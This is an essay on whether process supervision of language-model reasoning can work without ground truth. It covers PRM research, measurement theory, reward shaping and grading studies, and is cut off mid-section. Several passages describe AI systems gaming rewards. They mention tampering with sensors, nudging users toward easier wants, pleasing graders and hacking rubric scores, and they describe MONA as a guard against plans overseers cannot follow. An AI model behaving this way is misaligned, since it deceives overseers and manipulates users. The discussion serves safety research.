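# Can step-level supervision work without a ground truth to check the steps against?

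## What step-level supervision is, and what it means to lack a ground truth

Step-level supervision, which many papers call process supervision, means scoring each step of a language model's reasoning separately, either to train the model or to choose among its answers. The usual alternative is an outcome reward, a single score for the final answer regardless of the reasoning that led to it. In step-level supervision, the grader may be a person or another language model, called a judge model. Because people are slow and expensive, developers often train a process reward model to take over the grading and score each step given the steps before it.

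The method developed in mathematics. If a solver has written 5x = 2(3x − 7), the next line 5x = 6x − 14 is right whatever the grader thinks of it. A ground truth is a standard like this one, independent of the grader's opinion. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists later applications in code, machine translation, robotics, web browsing and medical reasoning, and other developers are trying the method on moral argument, research plans and prose. Much of this work has no independent standard, or has one that nobody checks. Examiners who mark essays and clinical performances have long had the same difficulty, and there is a research literature on their marking.

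Consider an invented patient, a frail man of 86 with a bowel tumour that gives him little trouble so far. His doctors ask a model whether he should have it removed, and the model answers in four steps:

1. About one in ten patients as frail as he is die within three months of this operation.
2. Because he is frail, a geriatrician should assess him, and the team should ask what matters most to him, before anyone recommends surgery.
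3. He wants above all to stay in his own home, so the danger of losing his independence outweighs the extra year or two that the operation might give him.
4. The team should therefore advise against the operation.

An outcome reward would score only step 4, and it is hard to see what it would score that step against. The doctors could watch how he fares, but they would see only the result of the course they chose, and a sound decision can end badly. A step-level grader would score all four steps. She might accept steps 1 and 2 and reject step 3, and the model would learn far more from that than from a verdict on the conclusion. The difficulty is finding something to compare step 3 with.

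### How mathematics supplied the first step labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. To get step labels, they showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that is incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and everything after it counted as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

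Models trained only on final answers got the answer wrong about as often as models trained to imitate complete human solutions (23.5 percent against 22.3 percent). But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8 percent of those from the answer-trained models contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4 percent of those from the models trained to imitate. One solution, to a problem about face masks, includes the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two, but an outcome reward would still give it full credit because it reaches the correct answer of 12.

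Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward model trained without step labels did nearly as well as one trained with them, suggesting that such labels may not be indispensable. They used each reward model to pick the best of 96 solutions from the imitator. Among the selected solutions with correct answers, 4.4 percent contained faulty steps when the reward model had learned only which final answers were right, compared with 3.5 percent when it had learned from step labels. They caution that this result may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely produces the right number.

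Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) worked with harder problems and on a much larger scale. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one path. The process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from many samples for 78.2 percent of the test problems, more than either a majority vote or a reward model trained on outcomes. On science and mathematics exams newer than the model's training data, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome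 model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, then took the human out. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated that potential by rollouts, complete continuations that a model samples from a given point. From step *i* a model writes *N* continuations, and a program compares each final answer *a*ⱼ with the known answer *a*\*. The soft label for the step is the share that match:

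$$y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

A hard label is 1 if any continuation matches and 0 if none does. Hard labels from four continuations agreed with the researchers' own marks on 86 percent of 160 steps. More continuations made the hard labels worse, probably because with enough attempts one of them reaches the right answer even from a bad step. Training with the labels still raised a small model, Mistral-7B, from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K, while an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8 percent.

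Something shifted between the human marks and the rollouts, and the common name "step score" hides it. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out, a step label can stand for the step's local correctness or for its expected contribution to the answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses local correctness, and follows it only as far as the first error, since after that it may no longer be clear what "correct" means. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the expected contribution, and defines the quality of the reasoning up to step *t* on problem *x* as

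$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

For the man with the tumour, this quantity is undefined because the event inside the brackets has no definition. Local correctness still applies, at least in form, since one can ask a geriatrician whether step 3 is right.

All three of the early projects relied on a ground truth. Uesato's annotators had a reference solution, Lightman's had the final answer, and Wang's program used the final answer alone. Lightman and colleagues also needed an answer key to screen labelers, admitting only those who agreed with the researchers' own marks on at least 75 percent of a set of test questions. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that step labels still come mostly from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. The main new method it describes is checking steps in the proof language Lean, which makes the ground truth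 stricter and so doesn't help with the surgical patient.

### Why safety researchers wanted to supervise process

The idea of rewarding reasoning is older than these experiments and came from people thinking about tasks with no answer key. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* traces it through the writer Holden Karnofsky and the research organisation Ought to Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that for forecasts over decades, policy and research on AI safety itself, gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Yet people trust some things they have never seen work. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold because they understood the plan and its parts.

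Ought's other argument is that systems can cheat on outcome measures. An outcome measure only approximates what people want, and a capable system under pressure to raise it will use whatever route is easiest, including tampering with the sensors. In a milder example from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction has a reason to nudge them towards wants that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, an action earns no extra reward for changing what they later want, so training does not favour the nudge.

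*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turns this into a training rule. For each action, the model receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later outcomes add nothing to that reward, so the model has no reason to learn a multi-step plan that the overseer cannot follow. The model can still hack the reward within a single step, raising its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. The paper describes this as the easier problem.

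Whether steps are easier to judge than outcomes depends on the overseer. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere, though process feedback demands more human understanding. One can optimise a chip layout for power and area without knowing how to design one, but marking the steps of the design requires that knowledge. An overseer who approves step 3 of the surgical advice is giving an opinion, and a policy (the model in training) will learn to produce steps that win approval. Removing outcome feedback stops the policy from earning reward by tampering with results, but it can still earn reward by pleasing the grader. Lightman and colleagues found that in mathematics the safer method also performed better. They also wrote that nobody knew how far this result would generalise beyond mathematics, and the safety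 case was mostly about tasks outside mathematics.

### Three ways to lack a ground truth

Machine-learning papers tend to call any task that a program cannot check "non-verifiable". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, puts "the vast majority of real-world tasks" in that class. The class is too broad to reason about, since the four steps of the surgical argument alone include three different situations.

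Step 1 is a case of unconsulted truth. A surgical registry could supply the death rate among such patients, but a grader who scores the step from memory has not checked it. The same is true of mathematics problems whose answers the researchers have hidden, and of many actions of software agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of such actions is not clear-cut at the time and has to be estimated from later outcomes. Methods that label steps by repeated checking, without answers, are easiest to judge in this situation, because the experimenter can compare the labels with the answers afterwards and count the errors.

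Graders check step 2 against an agreed rule instead of the truth. Suppose the hospital's guideline requires a geriatric assessment before surgery on frail patients. Any grader with the guideline can check whether the step follows it, and two graders ought to agree. But the rule may be wrong for this man, and if the guideline changes next year, the same step will go from being graded right to being graded wrong, even though the patients haven't changed.

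Step 3 is an open dispute. A surgeon and a geriatrician may agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about how much risk to the man's independence an extra year of life is worth, or how firmly to hold him to a wish he expressed on one bad afternoon. Whether he later dies or recovers will not settle the disagreement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes a roughly similar distinction. It suggests that its method of scoring process could extend to mathematical proofs, which have no simple answer to match but do have reference solutions, and that the method may not transfer to open-ended tasks without any ground truth.

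Graders can disagree even when a question has a definite answer, so low agreement does not show that the ground truth is missing. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites a kappa of about 0.6 among expert judges of creative writing and treats such noise as inherent in the field. But Uesato's annotators, who were grading solutions to grade-school math problems, also had low agreement on one of their two tasks. Their kappa was .915 when they looked for the first error in the training solutions, and only .34 when they judged whether a solution with the right answer was sound throughout. Part of the drop comes from the way kappa corrects for chance. Raw agreement on the second task was still 87 percent, but the two figures together imply that chance alone would have produced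 about 80 percent, because most solutions were sound. Annotators also made simple mistakes, and one failed a good solution because it contained a blank line.

*PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a process reward model for systems that search documents before they answer, raises a similar puzzle. The paper compares its labels with those of stronger models and reports a kappa of 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on search steps and 0.12 on reasoning steps. It attributes the low agreement on reasoning steps to the subjectivity of judging whether a step adds "new useful information". That may be right, but a vague question would also produce low agreement, and reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit. Telling an open dispute from a badly worded criterion requires sharpening the wording, giving the graders the facts and checking whether they still disagree.

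### The vocabulary of marking

Educational measurement has names for these problems. In 1890 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote of the "element of chance" in competitive examinations, and Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, uses the phrase for the fallibility of human marking in general.

Holistic scoring gives one overall judgement of the work. Analytic scoring gives a separate score for each criterion, and the examiner usually adds these up. A rubric is the written set of criteria, often with weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, along with the standard view that holistic scoring is quicker but less informative.

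Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur with another grader, task or occasion. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended quality. Shepard (2016) stresses that in the definition now standard among American testing bodies, validity attaches to an interpretation of scores for a particular use. Step scores may, for example, be valid for selecting among finished answers but not for training a policy. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models often do better than outcome models at selection, but that their advantage is less clear when a policy trains against them and can exploit their errors.

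A measure can be reliable without being valid, as *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for scoring with judge models, points out. Two surgeons from the same department may agree on step 3 every time because they share a prejudice. Eckes describes two ways to look for such a fault, which are to compare a grader with other graders or with an external criterion, typically benchmark scores that experts have set by consensus. He notes that graders may agree closely and still be inaccurate. For step 1, the registry would reveal the inaccuracy. In an open dispute, graders can be compared only with each other or with a panel whose consensus is itself an opinion, so the comparison can't show whether agreement comes from insight or from shared habit. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about training. The less a reward depends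 on independent evidence, the more exposed it is to correlated errors and exploitation.

Graders also make systematic errors. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) catalogues effects that researchers had studied over some 75 years, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looks for several of them in judge models. Severity is a constant tendency to score lower than other graders, and leniency is a constant tendency to score higher. The halo effect occurs when a grader's general impression of the work influences the scores for its parts. A grader who favours the operation may unknowingly mark down even the mortality figure in step 1, so that the four scores reflect little more than one opinion. Rater drift is a change over time in how a grader applies the same standard. Lightman and colleagues guarded against it by including 10 to 20 control problems in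 each round of labelling and dismissing labellers whose quality had fallen too far, which again required a key.

### Criterion and position

An analytic rubric splits a judgement by criterion. Step-level supervision splits it by position in the reasoning. For the surgical advice, a rubric might ask whether the answer states the risk of the operation, whether it respects the patient's wishes, whether it mentions alternatives and whether his daughter could understand it. The grader reads the whole answer for each question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the arithmetic that training uses. A judge model marks each criterion *k* as met (*g*ₖ = 1) or unmet (*g*ₖ = 0), and with weights *w*ₖ, leaving penalties aside, the reward is

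$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A process reward model, by contrast, scores step 3 in the light of steps 1 and 2, usually before step 4 exists.

The two splits treat a single failure differently. Rubric scores are added together, so strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. Step scores are combined in ways that let one weak step pull down the whole score. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, and Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score as the overall score. If three steps of the surgical argument score 0.9 each and the disputed step scores 0.2, the average is 0.73, the product is 0.15 and the minimum is 0.2. Using the product or minimum makes sense for a proof, because one false line invalidates it. In the surgical argument, it lets the step the graders understand least determine the verdict.

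Order also matters because a step may rest on a mistaken one. Step 4 follows well enough from step 3, but if step 3 is mistaken, it is unclear whether labelers should credit step 4 as a valid inference or mark it down as a wrong conclusion. In mathematics, labelers avoid this question by stopping at the first error. When competent people disagree about step 3, they also disagree about where the first error is, and so about which steps remain to be marked. Labelers also cannot score a missing step. If the model never mentions a stent, which might keep the bowel open without major surgery, all four of its steps may pass, whereas a rubric with a line for alternatives would catch the omission.

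Most educational research on splitting a judgement into parts is about separate criteria rather than steps, so it applies to step scores only where its findings do not depend on order. Some marking does go step by step. Mathematics teachers give marks for working, and many mark schemes credit later lines that follow correctly from an earlier mistake, which is one practical answer to the puzzle about step 4. *MathEDU* (2025) likewise has a tutoring model judge whether a student's answer is right, pick out the incorrect equations in the working and write feedback on them. Medical examinations use a similar method, in which an examiner watches a candidate take a history or examine a patient and ticks off each action on a checklist. However, the examiner will usually tick an item whether or not the one before it made sense.

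## What measurement theory predicts when a judgement is split into parts

A grader who marks the surgical advice step by step produces four scores, while a holistic grader produces one. Measurement theory treats each score as a mixture of signal and error, and it predicts how useful the extra scores are, given a few assumptions about the errors. The prediction depends heavily on how the scores are used. A good total is enough for choosing among finished answers, but training a model to reason differently requires knowing which step was weak.

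### Adding step scores together

Suppose a grader scores every step of many answers, and the step scores have a variance (a measure of their spread) of 1. Of this variance, 0.30 comes from real quality shared by all the steps of an answer, because some answers are better reasoned throughout. The other 0.70 comes from error, which is independent from step to step. A single step score then has a reliability of 0.30. If the grader averages five steps of an answer, the variance from shared quality stays at 0.30, while the errors partly cancel and their variance shrinks to 0.70/5 = 0.14. The mean has a reliability of 0.30/0.44, or 0.68.

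Charles Spearman and William Brown published the general rule separately in 1910. If one score has reliability ρ, the mean of *k* equally good scores with independent errors has

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Reliability rises quickly at first and then more slowly as testing time increases. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, give reliabilities for patient management problems, which are simulated cases that medical candidates work through on paper or screen. Reliability is .36 for one hour of testing, .53 for two, .69 for four and .82 for eight. Applying the formula to the first figure gives the other three. Examiners often ask for at least .80, which here takes a full working day of testing.

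The formula compares the reliability of five step scores with that of one step score, not with that of a holistic score. A grader who gives one overall mark has also read all five steps, so her mark may be as reliable as the mean of the five step scores.

The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent across steps. If real quality still accounts for 0.30 of the variance, but the grader's general impression of the answer accounts for another 0.30 and affects every step equally, only 0.40 is independent error. Averaging five steps reduces the independent error to 0.08 but doesn't reduce the variance from the general impression, so reliability falls to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.30 + 0.08) = 0.44. Marking more steps can't raise reliability above 0.30/0.60 = 0.50.

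The halo can also be mistaken for reliability. Under these assumptions, any two step scores from the same grader correlate at 0.60. An experimenter who took that correlation as the reliability of a single step would put 0.60 into the formula and calculate a reliability of 0.88 for the five-step mean, twice its real value.

### Dividing the variance among its sources

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed, replaces the single error term with several. It divides the variance of scores among works, graders, tasks, occasions and their combinations, then predicts how reliable the scores would be if the marking were arranged differently. For a language model, the works are its answers, the tasks are the problems it was given, and an occasion is one call to a judge model.

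*LLM Judges as Raters* divides the variance in scores from 12 judge models that each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times. Differences between essays on the same topic account for 57 percent of the variance, and differences in severity between judges for 17 percent. Another 14 percent comes from judges differing on particular essays beyond their differences in severity, and 8 percent from a judge giving the same essay a different score on a repeat scoring. Most of the rest comes from differences between topics.

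These components imply that one judge, scoring once, ranks essays on the same topic with a reliability of about 0.72. Calling the same judge repeatedly raises that only to 0.80, because its preferences persist across calls. Ten different judges scoring once each would reach 0.96.

The same reasoning applies to the invented step scores. Write σ²<sub>w</sub> for the variance between works, σ²<sub>wg</sub> for graders' impressions of particular works, σ²<sub>ws</sub> for the ways a work is better at one step than at another, and σ²<sub>e</sub> for what is left. If *n*<sub>g</sub> graders each mark *n*<sub>s</sub> steps, the reliability of the average is

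$$\frac{\sigma^2_w}{\sigma^2_w + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{wg}}{n_g} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ws}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_g n_s}}$$

With the values above (0.30, 0.30, 0 and 0.40), two graders who mark five steps each have a reliability of 0.61, while one grader who marks fifty steps has a reliability of only 0.49. If five graders mark one step each, their different impressions average out like any other error, and reliability returns to 0.68. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth recommend this arrangement for clinical examinations, with a different examiner at each station. They argue that reliability comes from sampling widely across cases and examiners and depends little on how structured the marking is. The arrangement works only if the graders form their impressions independently, which five calls to one judge model may not do.

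### Why a reliable total is not enough

In the formula for the total's reliability, σ²<sub>ws</sub> is in the denominator with the errors. An examiner who wants one mark for the whole work treats the difference between a good step 2 and a bad step 3 as a nuisance, but step-level training depends on that variation. In the first example, where all the real quality was common to every step, the total had a respectable reliability of 0.68 even though the differences between steps were entirely noise.

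With equal variances and independent errors, the difference between two scores that each have reliability *r* and that correlate at *c* has reliability

$$r_D = \frac{r-c}{1-c}$$

If two step scores each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.6, and they correlate at 0.5, then 0.5 of each score's variance is shared between the steps, 0.1 is real quality specific to that step, and 0.4 is error. Subtracting one score from the other removes the shared part but not the error, so the reliability of the difference is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The sum of the same two scores has a reliability of 0.73. If the scores are normally distributed and the steps are equally good on average, the grader correctly identifies the weaker step about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Raising the reliability of the difference to 0.8 would take 16 independent gradings of each step, while two would be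 more than enough for the sum.

A difference between someone's scores on two short parts of a test can disappear when they are measured again. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011) took the answers of several thousand prospective teachers and rearranged the questions into three matched forms, each with ten questions in mathematics and ten in science. On one form, 384 people scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, a profile that would send most of them to extra science lessons. On each of the other forms, only 68 percent of them did better in mathematics than in science. Another 373 people scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, and about half of them did better in science when measured again. The mathematics questions were somewhat easier, which explains part of the contrast between the groups, but a profile that about half the people in a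 group don't repeat is a poor basis for planning their lessons.

Mathematical reasoning is a much more favourable case. An otherwise perfect solution can contain a slip in algebra, so the quality of one step need not track the quality of the others, and two competent checkers will nearly always agree about the slip. If two step labels each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.3, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.86. Wang's team could also measure a step's chance of leading to a correct answer again by running more continuations from it, because a program could check the answer each one reached, whereas the nearest equivalent for step 3 of the surgical advice is another opinion.

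### When a part score is worth having

Test publishers face this problem when schools and candidates ask for a score on each part of a test. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2008), Shelby Haberman, a statistician at the American testing company ETS, proposed reporting a subscore only if it estimates the candidate's true score on that part better than the total score does. The true score is the score without measurement error. The total score can help estimate it because people who do well overall tend to do well on each part.

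The rule compares two proportions, each showing how much of the squared error an estimate removes relative to guessing the average for everyone. For the subscore, the proportion equals its reliability *r*<sub>s</sub>. For the total, it is the reliability of the total *r*<sub>x</sub> multiplied by the squared correlation between the true subscore *s*<sub>t</sub> and the true total *x*<sub>t</sub>. So a subscore adds value when

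$$r_s > \rho^2(s_t, x_t)\, r_x$$

Sinharay and colleagues apply this to an invented candidate, Mary Poppins, who scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics on a real teaching test but is close to average overall. Estimating her true mathematics score from her observed one, pulled part of the way towards the mean to allow for error, gives 13.1. Estimating it from her total gives 18.3. The first estimate is more trustworthy because the subscore's proportion is .85 and the total's is .76. On the same test, the reading, social studies and science subscores all fail this comparison, so a candidate's total predicts her true science score better than her observed science score does.

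Most subscores fail the comparison with the total score. In a survey of 25 operational tests that Sinharay and colleagues report, 16 had no subscore that passed, although several of the publishers were reporting subscores anyway. Simulations suggested that, to pass, a part needs roughly 20 questions and a true correlation below about .85 with the other parts. Even a long part can fail. A 55-question vocabulary score had a reliability of .85, but the total did better, at .87. A plausible list of skills is not enough either. An expert committee divided competence with information technology into seven areas for one test, but the candidates' answers showed only one underlying factor, and the publisher reports one score.

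Applied to the two step scores above, Haberman's rule gives 0.60 for the step's own score and 0.67 for the total. Anyone who wanted to know how good step 3 really was would do better to look at the sum for both steps. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut fitted to simulated examinations:

$$\text{value added} = 1.15 + 0.51\,r_1 - 0.67\,r_2$$

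Here *r*₁ is the subscore's reliability and *r*₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test after correction for error. A result above 1 favours the subscore. For the two steps, the corrected correlation is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and the result is 0.90. For the mathematical labels, which have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.3, the result is 1.39.

Even a noisy part score can be a better guide to ability on that part than the total score, if the parts are distinct enough. Benton (2012), in *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest to make reporting subscores worthwhile*, shows that in a test with *k* equal parts, this holds at any reliability if the true correlation between parts is below (√*k* − 1)/(*k* − 1). The limit is 0.41 for two parts and 0.31 for five. School subjects are much more closely related than that. In examinations taken at 16 in England, true ability in biology,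 chemistry and physics correlates at about 0.9, and Benton calculates that each science needs 60 marks before its own score becomes the better guide. A single step of reasoning usually gets one mark. Whether the steps of an argument are as closely related as biology and chemistry has to be measured, and the answer probably varies with the kind of argument.

A compromise is to take a weighted average of the subscore and the total, which gives 14.4 for Mary and is generally more accurate than either alone. Benton warns that giving the total a heavy weight risks reporting the overall score to candidates several times under different names. The same risk applies to training, where the part that comes from the total is the same for every step of an answer and so cannot help distinguish the steps.

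Step scores that fail the test can add only a limited amount to the prediction of an outside outcome, such as how patients fare. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) shows that the share of variance in such an outcome that subscores explain beyond the total cannot exceed the reliability of the part of the subscores that the total does not predict, so the subscores add nothing if that part is noise.

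### Which errors a policy learns from

During training, a policy usually generates several rollouts for the same problem, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Grader errors matter to the extent that they change the rollouts' relative scores.

A constant severity drops out. If a judge takes ten points off everything, the gaps between rollouts stay as they were. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use a standard model of preferences in which this is visible at once:

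$$\Pr(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{e^{r(\tau)}+e^{r(\tau')}}$$

The left side is the probability that a grader prefers answer τ to answer τ′, and *r* is the reward. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change this probability. So the 17 percent of variance that came from some essay judges being more lenient than others would be harmless if one judge scored all the rollouts for a problem. If a lenient judge scored some and a severe judge scored others, the difference between the judges would look like a difference between the answers.

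A grader who scores every step 0.1 too high adds 1 to the total for a ten-step answer and 0.4 for a four-step answer. If training sums the step scores, this constant leniency rewards the policy for writing more steps. Averaging the scores removes this incentive, but a bad step then lowers the score less in a long answer than in a short one.

Independent error wastes some updates by sending them the wrong way, but it has no consistent direction, so the mistakes cancel over enough rollouts. A preference for a style does not cancel, because it consistently favours rollouts that have the style over those that lack it. In the halo example, the five-step mean had a variance of 0.68, of which 0.30 was quality, 0.30 impression and 0.08 independent error. If only the highest-scoring answers are kept, then for every point by which they beat the average, about 0.44 is quality, 0.44 is impression and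 0.12 is independent error (again assuming that the components are normally distributed). The independent error does not carry over to the next answer. But the impression may come from something the policy can reproduce, such as a confident tone or a mention of the patient's family, and in that case training reinforces it as fast as it reinforces quality. Scoring each answer more times removes only the independent error.

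A halo effect occurs when a grader's general impression of an answer influences her score for each step. If she judges each step properly and then adds the same amount to every score because of that impression, the differences between steps in that answer stay the same. If she instead gives every step an 8 because she likes the answer, the scores don't show which steps are better. The policy then receives an outcome reward copied onto each step.

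### Step rewards that cannot mislead

Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system learns from rewards, has its own theory of intermediate scores. Adding rewards along the way to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 on reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, the best plan is to ride in circles and collect the bonus forever. Researchers saw this happen in 1998, when a simulated rider they had rewarded for heading towards the goal kept circling its starting point.

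Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. Give every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), an estimate of how promising it is, and reward each move from *s* to *s*′ with the change:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The letter *a* stands for the action taken, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A bicycle that moves towards the goal gains 3 points and loses them when it turns back, so a full circle earns nothing. By the theorem, the same policies are best with and without the bonus. When γ is 1, the theorem also requires that every attempt eventually ends and that the end state has a potential of zero.

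In step-level supervision, a grader could therefore score how promising the reasoning looks after each step and reward the policy for the change in score. The score, Φ, can be any function of the state, so even absurd scores could not alter which policy is best and would only slow learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that such bonuses have the same effect as a choice of starting estimates for the learner, which experience later corrects.

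In the theorem, though, that experience comes from the original reward. With γ at 1, the bonuses along an answer add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is zero, this sum is the same for every answer to a problem, so without a trustworthy final reward all answers tie and the policy learns nothing. If the grader's last estimate is kept instead of being set to zero, the sum is her opinion of the finished answer minus a constant, which is a holistic score split across the steps. The theorem's protection therefore covers step scores that supplement an outcome reward, whereas the safety researchers in the previous section wanted step scores that could replace one.

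### Whether outcomes already contain the step information

Where a good outcome measure exists, step labels may be less necessary than they seem. Jia and colleagues prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Their method estimates step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals. Any algorithm that requires step scores can then use these estimates.

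The obvious worry is that errors might offset each other, with one step priced too high and another too low. The proof deals with this by using states that many different routes pass through. If the estimates before such a state were wrong in varying ways, they could not all match the varying errors after it, and the totals would come out wrong. For answers of *H* steps and a set of *n* recorded answers, the error in judging a policy is at most proportional to

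$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *C* measures how much more often the new policy visits any state and action than the recorded data did, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Since *H* enters as a power of 3/2 and *n* as a square root, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed for the same guarantee by eight.

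The theorem rests on demanding assumptions. Each step must have a true reward, the outcome must be the sum of these rewards, the true reward function must be among the candidates, and the recorded data must cover what the new policy will do. In language, if the state is the whole text so far, only one route leads to each state, so the same step never appears after two different histories. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage then becomes coverage of entire answers, which can be exponentially worse. The theorem shows that outcomes are not inherently less informative than step labels, but its guarantee is weak for a model that writes each argument afresh.

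Two further theorems in the paper apply to labels made from rollouts. Wang's team estimated a step's potential, its chance of leading to the right answer, which reinforcement learning calls a Q-value. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which a policy trained to maximise the sum of Q-values falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the possible reward. Each Q-value already includes the reward expected from later steps, so summing Q-values counts the same expected reward repeatedly, and a route through states with high Q-values can outscore one that ends better. Maximising the sum of advantages instead preserves the best policy. The advantage is the Q-value minus the average expected reward before the step, so it rewards the change in expected reward, as potential-based shaping does. Neither theorem is an objection to ranking finished solutions by Q-values, which is how Wang's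 team first used them.

The equivalence of outcome and step supervision also has limits when the learner gathers its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar near-equivalence for that setting, again under a condition on coverage. They also construct a family of two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed grows with the square of the problem's dimension *d* under step rewards, but exponentially in *d* under outcome rewards. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares the two kinds of supervision on a narrower task, learning from a fixed number of examples to check whether a chain of steps reaches the right answer. In one illustration, a lawyer or a process reward model labels each of the 12 steps in a legal assistant's reasoning. The comparison assumes the labels are correct, but getting correct labels is most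 of the difficulty in legal reasoning. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when learners see every step of worked examples, the number of examples they need no longer depends on the length of the reasoning, though these learners copy good steps and receive no scores.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different assumptions about how closely outcomes depend on steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a model trained only on outcomes must come to represent which steps are correct if it predicts the outcome well, the input alone is not enough to predict the outcome, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. Grade-school arithmetic meets the last condition, and Uesato's team found that a reward model trained without step labels did almost as well there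 as one trained with them. The surgical advice does not meet it, because the patient's outcome reveals little about whether step 3 was correct.

### What the calculations take for granted

Every example in this section starts from the assumption that 0.30 of the variance is real quality, which a table of scores cannot establish. Generalizability theory treats whatever the graders agree on as quality, so a prejudice they share is included in σ²<sub>w</sub>. Adding graders who share it makes the scores more reliable but no more correct. For example, ten of the essay judges together would have a reliability of 0.96, yet each one's scores correlated with the human marks at only about 0.5. Error in the human marks explains some of this low correlation, but the variance components alone cannot show how much.

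In the theorems about rewards, Jia and colleagues similarly assume that each step has a true reward before they ask how to estimate it. It is not clear that step 3 of the surgical advice has one.

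## Experiments comparing analytic and holistic scoring of written work

In 1912, 142 American teachers marked the same two English papers out of 100. Their marks ranged from 60 to 97 on one paper and from 50 to 97 on the other. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) describes this experiment and a repeat almost a century later, in which teachers trained in assessing writing still gave marks from 50 to 93. Studies in which people scored the same work both ways have produced conflicting results on whether analytic scoring helps. It may reduce such disagreement because it stops one teacher from marking the spelling while another marks the ideas.

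### A Swedish gain and a Turkish loss

Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to grade the same four 12-year-old pupils either analytically or holistically, based on four pieces of writing by each pupil in English as a foreign language. The 11 teachers in the holistic group read all 16 texts in one sitting and gave each pupil a single grade on a six-point scale. The 13 in the analytic group received the texts in four batches over a term, graded each text as it came, and used those grades to decide on an overall one. Pairs of teachers in the analytic group agreed on a pupil's overall grade 66 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in the holistic group.

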